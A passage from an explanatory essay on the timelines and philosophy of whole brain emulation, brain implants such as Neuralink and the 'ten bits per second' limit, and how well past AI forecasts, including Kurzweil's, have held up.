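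Microscopes that record neural activity can pick out single neurons only in the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain, because living tissue scatters light. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be feasible. They plan to collect both the wiring and the activity of small brains, learn how to predict activity from wiring, and then work out the activity of larger brains from their structure.

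The prospects for human emulation therefore depend heavily on whether we can work out how a brain functions from its structure. The worm experiment is evidence that we can't, at least from wiring alone. Minnick's fly is evidence that wiring predicts much of the function in some pathways but is badly misleading in others. Expansion microscopy may help because, unlike an electron microscope, it can show which proteins are at a synapse, and these affect how the synapse behaves. But nobody yet knows how many kinds of protein a model would need.

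AI could speed up some of this work, and it has already sped up neuron tracing. Reconstructing a fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work in 2018, compared with about 19 minutes with FlyWire. Schons doubts that the rest will speed up as much, because preparing brain tissue takes as long as the chemistry requires and dozens of steps can go wrong. Slow experiments also limit AI research, but they probably limit brain copying more. An AI that could predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and proteins would remove the biggest obstacle, but training it would first require recordings from living animals.

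Progress may also be slow because so few people are working on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons thinks the data needed to emulate a brain of under a million neurons would cost about $100 million, which is very little compared with what companies spend on AI.

### When do neuroscientists expect it?

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that human brain emulation will happen, probably in a few decades. One of the institute's scientists helped to write the 2025 report. Schons expects an accurate emulation of something like a fly or a young fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons also says that the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early, which would put it as late as the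 end of the century.

A wider group of 312 neuroscientists, surveyed by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues for *What Are Memories Made Of?* (2025), was less optimistic. The median respondent expected a whole brain emulation of a worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. So Schons expects a fly or a fish at least ten years before the median respondent expects a worm.

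Both forecasts are opinions about something nobody has done for any animal. People who work on emulation know the latest methods better than most neuroscientists do, but probably chose the field partly because they were hopeful about it. The gap of about 75 years between the two dates for human brain emulation is a better guide to how uncertain the timing is than either date alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope to leave the problem of safe AI to enhanced or uploaded people, so it matters when uploading might become possible. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulations could arrive in time to help. On either forecast, they would arrive far too late if superintelligence is only a few years away, unless AI speeds up neuroscience far more than Schons expects.

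Even Schons's dates are for a generic human brain. Researchers would probably have to combine recordings and scans from many people to get enough data, so the first emulation would not be a copy of any one person. Uploading a particular person would mean recovering that person's memories from one brain. In the survey, 70.5% of the neuroscientists agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. But the group's median estimate was only about a 40% chance that anyone could extract even some of those memories from a brain's preserved structure, and about the same chance that this structure could be enough for an emulation.

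## Would an uploaded mind be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Suppose neuroscientists overcome all these obstacles and someone perfectly emulates a particular person's brain. The program remembers that person's childhood and makes the same jokes. It could still be unclear whether the program experiences anything, and whether the person has survived or has only been copied.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) treats consciousness and personal identity as separate questions. To show why, he imagines a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of you. The duplicate would be as conscious as you are, but if someone killed you, you would be dead even though the duplicate lived on. An upload might likewise be conscious without being the person whose brain it came from.

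Being conscious here means having experiences, such as tasting coffee or feeling a headache. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. Biological theorists think it needs living tissue, or at least the right chemistry. Chalmers is closer to the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either, so he sees no reason to assume that only neurons can. Still, each of us knows of at least one conscious brain and nobody knows of a conscious chip, so Chalmers needs a further argument.

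### Swapping neurons one at a time

He had given one in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995):

1. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did.
2. They go on until only chips remain. Each chip does its neuron's job, so the person behaves normally throughout and describes their experiences as they always would have.
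3. If the silicon brain has no experiences, they must have either vanished at a single swap or faded over many.
4. They would not vanish at a single swap, because one neuron can't make the difference between a rich conscious life and nothing.
5. They would not fade, because the person would then be badly wrong about their own experiences while thinking perfectly well.
6. The silicon brain is therefore conscious.

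Chalmers illustrates the fifth step with Joe, who is watching a basketball game with half his neurons replaced. Joe talks about the bright red uniforms but sees a tepid pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. He is unlike people falling asleep, who lose experience gradually but also lose the ability to tell shades of red apart. He is also unlike the blind patients who insist that they can see, because Chalmers thinks their reasoning is impaired. Joe reasons as well as anyone, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such a person could be so wrong about his own experience.

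This argument would show only that the silicon brain has some experience, so Chalmers adds another to show that it has the same kind. Suppose the person sees red where the silicon brain would see blue. If surgeons replaced a tenth of the brain at a time, at least one of the ten steps would have to change the colour noticeably. They could install the chips for that step next to the original tissue, with a switch between the two. Each flip of the switch would then change how an apple looked to the person, from red to blue or back, but the person wouldn't notice, even while staring at it.

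Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved anything. Both arguments rely on the principle that rational people who are paying attention notice large changes in their experience. This is sensible for people with ordinary brains, but nobody has tested it on anyone like Joe. The chips also guarantee that Joe will say he sees bright red, whatever he sees. A biological theorist would expect him to say so and be wrong, and may not find this as absurd as Chalmers does.

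### Which step do the critics reject?

The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulation isn't the thing it simulates, since a simulated rainstorm leaves everybody dry. Chalmers agrees about the rainstorm but replies that a simulated computer really is a computer. Wetness depends on what something is made of, while being a computer depends only on how its parts work together. Searle's objection is a reminder that simulating a brain needn't produce a mind, but it doesn't settle whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing.

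In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle also imagined a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced with silicon chips. The patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Searle thus rejects the fifth step. On his view, experience could fade without the patient being mistaken about it. The patient would be horrified but unable to tell anyone.

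Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to the horror Searle describes. The remaining neurons behave as they would have without the chips, and the chips do the work of the missing neurons. This is a strong reply, unless thoughts can change without any change in what the brain does. Searle would do better to say that experience fades and the patient doesn't notice, but then he has to accept that someone like Chalmers's Joe could be rational and still be wrong about his own experience.

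Others doubt the first step. Searle suggested that the chips might not work and might leave the patient paralysed. Chalmers answers that his principle covers only systems that have the brain's organisation, so a failed replacement wouldn't refute it. But as Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness needs. In that case, the principle could be true and silicon uploads would still be impossible.

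Mogensen also thinks the argument can be resisted partly because consciousness may be vague. Just as there may be no exact number of grains that makes a heap, there may be systems that are neither clearly conscious nor clearly not. If so, consciousness might be lost without any single neuron making the difference.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a biological view on different grounds. He suggests that experience is rooted in how living bodies keep themselves alive, down to the metabolism of single cells. On this view, a chip that passes on the right signals replaces only part of what a neuron does, so Seth too would deny the first step.

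In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) asks what the main scientific theories of consciousness imply for uploading. Global workspace theory holds that a mental state is conscious if it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. Higher-order thought theory holds that it is conscious if the mind has a thought about it. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so a state running on silicon could be conscious. The philosopher Ned Block favours a third, biological theory, which ties consciousness to the brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery.

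Some of Block's evidence comes from an experiment in which people glimpse three rows of four letters. If a cue then points to one row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that they consciously see all the letters, although most never become available to report. If he is right, consciousness isn't the same as availability, and global workspace theory is wrong. But this would be evidence against one functional theory, not that a brain has to consist of cells. Mandelbaum himself calls the biological theory very much alive but "extremely underspecified".

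Mandelbaum's own case against uploading is mostly about chemistry. Serotonin, dopamine and similar substances can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit, but a wiring map leaves them out. Drugs can make people calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering any connections. A copy of the wiring alone might therefore have no moods or desires, and Mandelbaum doubts that something without desires would do anything.

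That's a good argument against copying only the connectome, and the worm experiments support it. It is much weaker against a perfect emulation, which would include the effects of these chemicals. Mandelbaum replies that uploading was attractive because it seemed to require only the wiring. If an emulation has to reproduce every molecule, it may never be feasible. This makes uploading less likely, but it doesn't show that a perfect emulation would lack experience. *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading* (Hauskeller, 2012) makes the stronger claim that we have little reason to expect even an exact functional copy to have experiences like ours, or any at all.

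### A scan that leaves the original alive

Suppose the functionalists are right and uploads are conscious. Chalmers imagines that a man called Dave has his brain scanned without damage and then emulated on a computer. There are now two conscious beings, whom he calls BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember Dave's first day at school, love his friends, and think they own his house.

DigiDave's memories can't show that he is Dave, because BioDave has the same ones. They can't both be Dave, because then they would be the same person, yet BioDave may have toothache while DigiDave feels fine. Most people would say that Dave is still the man with the body and DigiDave is a copy.

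Now suppose the scan had destroyed Dave's brain. The computer would have received the same information and run the same program. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the original survives, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn him into Dave. This is Chalmers's main argument for thinking that destructive uploading is a form of death.

Some philosophers reply that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. If BioDave, the biological original, still exists, he is Dave's closest continuer. Otherwise DigiDave, the upload, is. But this makes whether DigiDave is Dave depend on what has happened to somebody else's body. A stricter version says that people survive only if they have exactly one psychological successor. Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, argues that a harmless scan would then end Dave's existence by giving him two successors. Martians could also end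 your existence in the middle of a sentence by secretly running a copy of you, and nobody would notice.

**Does identity matter?** The philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether we should care so much about identity. He imagined a person whose brain hemispheres are transplanted into two different bodies, with each resulting person continuing much of the original's mental life. The original can't be the same person as both. But if the original would have survived with only one hemisphere transplanted, it would be odd to count transplanting both as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which one person can have with two successors.

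Before the scan, on Parfit's view, Dave can look forward to both lives, and which of them is really his matters less. This answer avoids the contradiction better than the others, and Chalmers considers it the best reply for someone hopeful about uploading. It is less comforting after the scan. If a doctor offered BioDave a painless death because DigiDave would carry on, BioDave could reasonably object that he would miss everything that happened next. Parfit's view also leaves open which of them would own Dave's house.

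The roboticist Hans Moravec believed that a person is the pattern and process in the body, rather than the material supporting them. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote, in a passage that the physicist Mark Gubrud quotes. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay from the Brain Preservation Foundation, takes a similar view. It imagines people a century from now who can't believe their grandparents chose to die when they could have preserved their brains' wiring.

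Kurzweil defends this view by arguing that the body constantly exchanges its matter with its surroundings, so only the pattern lasts. In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, a chapter written with Susan Schneider, the philosopher Pete Mandik compares a mind to a novel. A publisher can print thousands of copies, but there is still only one story. Schneider and Mandik explain that on this view BioDave and DigiDave would be two copies of a single mind.

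Schneider disagrees with her co-author. Programs and stories, considered as abstract things, exist at no particular time and never change, whereas minds change. She thinks a mind is at best a program running on a particular machine, which is a physical thing in a particular place. Olson similarly objects that he is sometimes awake and sometimes asleep, and no pattern could be first one and then the other. The body's constant exchange of matter doesn't support the pattern view, because it shows only that a body can survive having its atoms replaced a few at a time. Gubrud suspects that "pattern" is a new word for the soul, something that can leave the body and carry the person with it.

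Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, grants that uploading doesn't preserve the particular individual, but says that it preserves the type, much as a second printing preserves a book. This more cautious claim is easier to defend, but someone who fears death probably wants to go on living, and may not be satisfied if only somebody of the same type does.

Schneider argues that ordinary objects move through space along continuous paths. But Dave's mind would have to reach the computer while his brain stayed where it was during the scan. Olson says that Schneider and Joseph Corabi also argued in 2012 that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that no material thing can survive such a gap.

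Olson says he can't follow their argument about gaps, but he reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that people are material things, and that a material thing can't continue unless some of its matter does. Nobody can send a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message. Olson also imagines two societies with the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrians want to bring Wittgenstein himself back to life, while the British want to make a replica. Both groups would have to do exactly the same thing. If uploading can move a person, there must be a difference between moving Wittgenstein and copying him, and it's hard to say what that difference would be.

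### Would a slower transfer help?

Perhaps Dave could avoid these problems by replacing 1% of his brain each month for 100 months. Each month's Dave seems to be the same person as the previous month's, so the last one should be the original Dave. Chalmers finds this plausible and calls gradual uploading the safest kind. He also leans towards thinking people could survive a sudden destructive upload, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

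Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the speed of replacement makes no difference to whether a person survives. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a whole brain would take about 1,000 days. Surgeons could keep going a little faster until they replaced all the neurons at once. Wiley and Koene see no speed at which survival could turn into death. They conclude that a person would survive both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy, or neither.

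Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A car remains the same car if a garage replaces its parts over many years, but not if the garage discards them all overnight and builds the same model from new ones. Weber thinks this is because a lasting object causes its own later states, and a new part needs time to become part of that object.

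A small model illustrates the idea. Suppose an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three days to settle in. After ten days, the settled parts make up this much of the object:

| Parts replaced each day | Settled parts after ten days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 70% |

If somebody replaces all 100 parts at once, none of the parts that cause the object's next state have settled in. Weber has therefore found a real difference between fast and slow replacement. But to show that people can survive only slow replacement, Weber has to assume that they depend on a lasting piece of hardware, which someone who holds the pattern view would deny. Weber also accepts that at some speeds it may be indeterminate whether the person survives.

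Philosophers remain divided over whether a duplicate would be the same person. A 2009 survey asked 931 of them about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. About 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. Among those who think personal identity is psychological, 67% chose survival and 22% death, compared with 12% and 70% among those who think it is biological. The answers depend heavily on which theory people already hold, so they are weak evidence about who is right.

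### Why not ask the upload?

DigiDave would say he is conscious, because Dave would have said so and the emulation reproduces whatever made Dave talk that way. His claim is true if the functionalists are right and false if the biological theorists are right, but the computer produces it through the same steps either way. Since he is equally likely to make the claim in both cases, it isn't evidence for either view.

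We normally trust people who say they are in pain, but we don't rely only on their words. Each of us is conscious and has a brain, and other people have brains of the same kind, which gives us a reason to believe them that we wouldn't have for DigiDave. If he is conscious, he may well know it, but he can't prove it to anyone else by saying so.

Chalmers accepts much of this. He says it would be pointless to carry out his experiment with the switch, because he already knows he would report a constant shade of red. He also predicts that most people will stop doubting once they have friends with partly silicon brains who behave normally. He may be right, but both theories predict normal behaviour. An upload's words could still reveal a faulty copy. If DigiDave complained that everything had gone dark, his engineers would know they had got something wrong.

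An uploaded person's word is not good evidence of who he is. He remembers walking into the clinic and may sincerely believe that the transfer worked, but so would a new person with copied memories. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which Schneider and Mandik discuss, Jake Sullivan has his brain scanned because a defect in its blood vessels could kill him, and is astonished to wake up still in his old body. His experience doesn't prove that the transfer failed, because his copy would be just as sure that it had succeeded.

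*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, an essay from the Carboncopies Foundation, objects that people let the original's testimony overrule the upload's. That's a fair objection to relying on testimony, since both would feel like the person who went in for the scan. The better reason to side with the original is that he has the same body and brain, which an observer could confirm without asking him.

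### What new evidence could narrow

Researchers could test the first step of Chalmers's argument by trying to build a device that does everything a neuron does, including responding to serotonin and dopamine. If every attempt failed for reasons of chemistry, silicon uploads would look much less likely. If such devices worked in patients' brains, that would remove Searle's worry about paralysis but not his worry about silent fading.

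Research on ordinary people could also help to choose between theories of consciousness, for instance by settling whether Block's volunteers really see all twelve letters. But everyone in such experiments has a biological brain, so the results might show which processes accompany experience in people without showing whether the same processes would produce it in silicon.

Evidence is less useful for settling questions of identity. Psychologists could measure how much of Dave's memory and character DigiDave has kept, which would show whether, as Mandelbaum worries, an energetic person had got a sluggish copy. But two philosophers could know every physical fact about both Daves and still disagree about which of them is Dave, because they disagree about what makes somebody the same person. Another scan probably wouldn't narrow that disagreement, though better arguments might.

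Schneider and Mandik describe a cautious policy of not moving to silicon until someone confirms that consciousness survives the change. If behaviour can't confirm it, cautious people may wait forever. Mandik calls the alternative, betting that uploading works, "metaphysical daring". He points out that daring people would make more copies of themselves and might come to outnumber the cautious, so a future full of confident uploads would not be evidence that uploading works.

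## Will people merge with machines through brain implants?

People who doubt that they would survive an upload could instead keep their brain and connect it to a computer. Kurzweil expects people to link their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. The link would rely on nanobots, tiny robots that would travel through blood vessels to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but nobody has built robots that can do this.

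Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 and says its long-term purpose is to let people live in symbiosis with AI. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying in 2018 that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 he predicted the company's first product, Telepathy, would outpace the fastest human speech and typing within a few years.

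Sam Altman gave the idea its Silicon Valley name in his 2017 essay *The Merge*, where he reported that most guesses about when people and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought a merger was probably the best outcome available, since two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $252 million from OpenAI and others (Chowdhry, *Merge Labs*, 2026). The company wants to raise the bandwidth between brains and computers by orders of magnitude, using methods much less invasive than implanted electrodes.

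All three men are talking about healthy people becoming far more capable. Existing implants help people with paralysis, though journalists often present them as the start of something bigger. In a LIFE magazine article also called *The Merge*, Vance describes Noland Arbaugh, the first Neuralink patient, as "the closest thing we have to a cyborg".

### From neuron to cursor

In January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The threads carry about 1,000 electrodes. The system works in four steps:

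1. Arbaugh tries to move his hand. Neurons in his motor cortex fire, although the signals can't reach his muscles.
2. The electrodes pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons, and the implant sends the data wirelessly to a computer.
3. A program called a decoder estimates the movement he intended. It learned to do this in earlier sessions, when he aimed at known targets on a screen.
4. The cursor moves, and he corrects it if it goes the wrong way.

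Speech implants work in much the same way. They record the brain's attempts to move the lips, tongue and throat, and a decoder turns these into sounds and then words, rather than reading finished sentences from the mind.

The signals from brain implants drift over time, so users have had to keep recalibrating their decoders. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that decoders it had trained on 50,000 hours of brain recordings worked for weeks without recalibration. Synchron, a rival, avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a vein, but this leaves them further from the neurons.

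### What the implants have achieved

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that companies use to seek approval, in patients with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for a trial isn't approval of the implant.

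Researchers score cursor control in bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one square from a grid of 1,024 takes ten bits, so one correct choice a second would score 10. Neuralink says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, that several participants have reached this range, and that its record is now 11.32. But scores from different tests are hard to compare. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, mouse users managed only about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. Users of the Brainfingers, a device that needs no surgery, managed less than 0.5.

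Some Neuralink participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag, but it gives no error rate, so the speed is hard to judge. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a similar system with two users, the faster of whom typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. For speech, Neuralink's goal is 140 words a minute, about the pace of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Zheng and Meister cite an earlier speech implant that reached 62 words a minute.

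**Durability.** Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of his brain, leaving only 10–15% of the implant working. In the second patient, 39% of the electrodes worked (Popular Science, *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*). Neuralink says it then made changes that improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. Another implant company, Paradromics (2026), announced more than four years of stable recordings, but from two sheep. The oldest Neuralink implant in a person is less than three years old.

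Neuralink says its device has caused no serious harm. Even if that is true of all 21 participants it had in January, the sample is so small that the risk could still be as high as about 13% per person (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The claim also comes from the company itself, and it may not cover harm from the surgery.

### Restoring and enhancing

Before his operation, Arbaugh used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. For him, a cursor that works as well as a mouse is an enormous improvement and may well justify brain surgery. Someone with working hands can already use a mouse. Even if they matched Neuralink's record, they would have had brain surgery to gain about 13% over the top of the normal range.

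A faster implant might change this calculation. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the existing record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". One order of magnitude above the current record would be about 113 bits per second. We can't judge from the progress so far whether that is possible, because the participants have been catching up with what healthy people can already do. Matching the speed of a hand is evidence that the decoder works, but going far beyond it would require the brain to produce more for the decoder to read.

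### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that it can't. They estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but act on only about ten. Their simplest example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A character counts as only one bit because English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. The table applies the same arithmetic to the implants.

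| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting with an implant | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Two-person typing study, faster user | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Earlier speech implant | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 words a minute | 11.7 |
| Recommended pace for a narrator | 160 words a minute | 13 |

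The typist may be slow only because fingers are slow. To check this, Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. If the hands were the bottleneck, people should take in information much faster than they act on it, but the two rates are similar.

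This is good evidence that much of the limit lies in the brain, but ten bits per second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister list about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 39 for speech, 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. Part of the spread comes from how researchers count. For instance, the list gives only about 13 for following spoken English, compared with 39 for speech, though listeners have to keep up with speakers.

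Even 50 bits per second would be only five times the typist's rate. If the brain can supply no more than that, almost all the capacity of a cable that could carry a million bits per second would go unused. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, since they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second.

Paradromics has measured more than 200 bits per second through its implant in preclinical tests. This doesn't contradict lower estimates of how much information a person can choose to send, because the figure measures how much the device can carry.

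### Can an implant get around the limit?

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who works at Paradromics and so has an interest in the answer, points out that a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate has only a few characters. An implant might likewise need thousands of electrodes to find ten bits per second of intention among the brain's other activity. That is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but they wouldn't raise the limit of ten bits per second.

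The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told Zimmer (2024) of the New York Times. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, the kind Musk wants to speed up.

A more promising reply is that nobody has measured thought directly. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that the existing figures come from people using their natural bodies, so plans might form faster than anyone can express them. If so, an implant that bypassed speech and movement could be an improvement.

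Jiang objects that a brain contains many words that a person considers and rejects, and impulses that they suppress. Suppose somebody replying to a rude email thinks of three insults and decides to send none of them. An implant that transmitted all three would have a higher data rate but be a worse way to communicate. The person has to choose what to send, and choosing may be the slow part.

Software can reduce the number of choices a user has to make by guessing what they want. Tesla Mag also reports that in October one of Neuralink's speech participants could start an AI agent by trying to say "Hey Neuralink" and naming a task, which the agent then carried out on his computer. A few words can start hours of work this way. But the extra capability comes from the agent, and a healthy person can use one by speaking aloud.

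Kurzweil could reply that he wants the additional thinking to take place in the cloud as part of the person's own mind. The two halves of a brain exchange information through roughly 200 million nerve fibres without putting any of it into words. If remote hardware could exchange information with the brain in the same way, typing speed would hardly matter. Zheng and Meister's estimate is therefore a strong objection to Musk's argument about slow fingers but a much weaker one to Kurzweil's prediction.

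Kurzweil's version, though, needs far more than faster cursor control. The hardware would have to read from and write to a vast number of neurons, and the brain would have to learn to use it as extra cortex. Neuralink's next step is to increase the number of electrodes from about 1,000 to 3,000. Nobody has shown that a human brain can think with an artificial addition, so Kurzweil's date of the 2030s is a guess.

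### Signals into the brain

Implants can also send signals to the brain. Jiang cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the brain gave a user a sense of touch and improved their control of a robotic arm. Attempts to restore sight have a worse record. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that patients with electrode arrays in their eyes had all remained legally blind and that the main manufacturers had gone out of business. BioWorld reports that Science Corporation has since raised $230 million to bring a newer retinal implant, Prima, to market.

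Zheng and Meister suggest that a blind person could instead have a computer describe the scene aloud, since nobody extracts more than about ten bits per second from it. Angle replies that people want to see, not only to know what is there. He imagines a game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop when a dog appears. Each picture requires only a one-bit decision, but a player who just heard "cat" and answered "left" would miss nearly all of the game. He is right that ten bits per second is a poor measure of experience. High-bandwidth implants could therefore be worth having even if they didn't make anyone think faster.

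The most ambitious hope is to write knowledge straight into the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who memorised at full speed day and night for 100 years would take in less than four gigabytes, which a home internet connection can deliver in minutes. But fast delivery is useless while nobody knows which of the brain's connections to change.

Skills are even harder to copy. A pianist's ability depends on hand size, muscle strength and years of correcting their own mistakes, so copying a pianist's brain activity into another person wouldn't make that person a pianist. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but not replace it, and leaves open whether anyone could write facts into a brain.

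Electrodes may also be the wrong tool. In November, Neuralink received a patent for neurons that would be grown outside the body and laid on the brain's surface. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that these neurons would grow into the brain, and that a device would write to them with light and read them with a camera or electrodes. This could avoid the damage from pushing wires into tissue, but a patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

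### Have people already merged with their phones?

Altman wrote in 2017 that the merger had "already started", because phones tell people what to do and search engines decide what they think. He said it could involve electrodes in the brain, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot".

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a more careful case for something similar in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while his friend Inga remembers it. Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Critics reply that a tool can help somebody think without being part of their thinking.

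A phone's address book may well meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions, but Altman's own examples fit them less well and sound more like being influenced by a machine than merging with one. Otto decides what goes into his notebook, whereas a company decides what appears in a social media feed. Altman also complained that he had trouble resisting what the algorithms pushed him to do.

But if Clark and Chalmers are right that a phone can be part of its user's mind, people began merging with their tools thousands of years ago, when they learned to write. On this view Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but it doesn't make him any faster than Inga. The view concerns where minds end, and it doesn't settle whether nanobots can reach the cortex or whether a brain can use a million bits per second.

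A brain implant would not help people keep up with AI either, which was Musk's reason for wanting a merger and is still a common one. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will probably need to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world. A person with a phone can already ask an AI for advice, but if the AI works much faster than they can follow, they must either slow it down or trust it. They would face the same choice with an implant that sent their instructions slightly faster.

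## Whose predictions have come true?

Nobody can yet check Kurzweil's date for connecting brains to the cloud, but he has published predictions since the 1980s, and the dates for many of them have passed. The same is true of some predictions by people who fear AI and by people who doubt it. To compare their records fairly, we need one standard for everyone. A forecast counts if it was stated in advance, gave a date and described the outcome clearly enough that people who disagree about AI can agree on whether it happened.

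Several famous forecasts had a date and turned out wrong. Simon predicted that by the mid-1980s machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Markram predicted that a human brain could be built by 2019. Good's forecast is harder to judge, because he only thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. A forecaster who says "60%" should be wrong about four times in ten, so a single miss is little evidence that the forecaster judged the odds badly.

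Forecasting contests deal with this by averaging over many questions. A common measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus, a forecasting website, reports that its users' combined forecasts scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, which is slightly better than always saying 50%. Metaculus points out that even an ideal forecaster would score badly on questions whose true probability was close to 50%.

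### Always twenty years away?

It's too early to judge most predictions of human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected from publications since 1950. Only 15 had already failed, so Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns instead of counting successes.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predicted dates for AI were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The failed predictions showed much the same pattern, so the later predictions may have come from the same kind of guesswork. The data gave little support to a popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 dates that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

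Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether a person was an expert, but it recorded how that person had arrived at a prediction. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

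Armstrong accepted the correction and sorted the predictions again. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. We would expect this if hopeful people are more likely to choose to work on AGI, but it doesn't show which group was more accurate.

Armstrong and Sotala's general argument, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such feedback. Forecasts of smaller, nearer events are therefore more useful for comparing people's records.

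### Grading Kurzweil

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Independent graders rated the predictions much less accurate.

| Graders | Year the predictions were for | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
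|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
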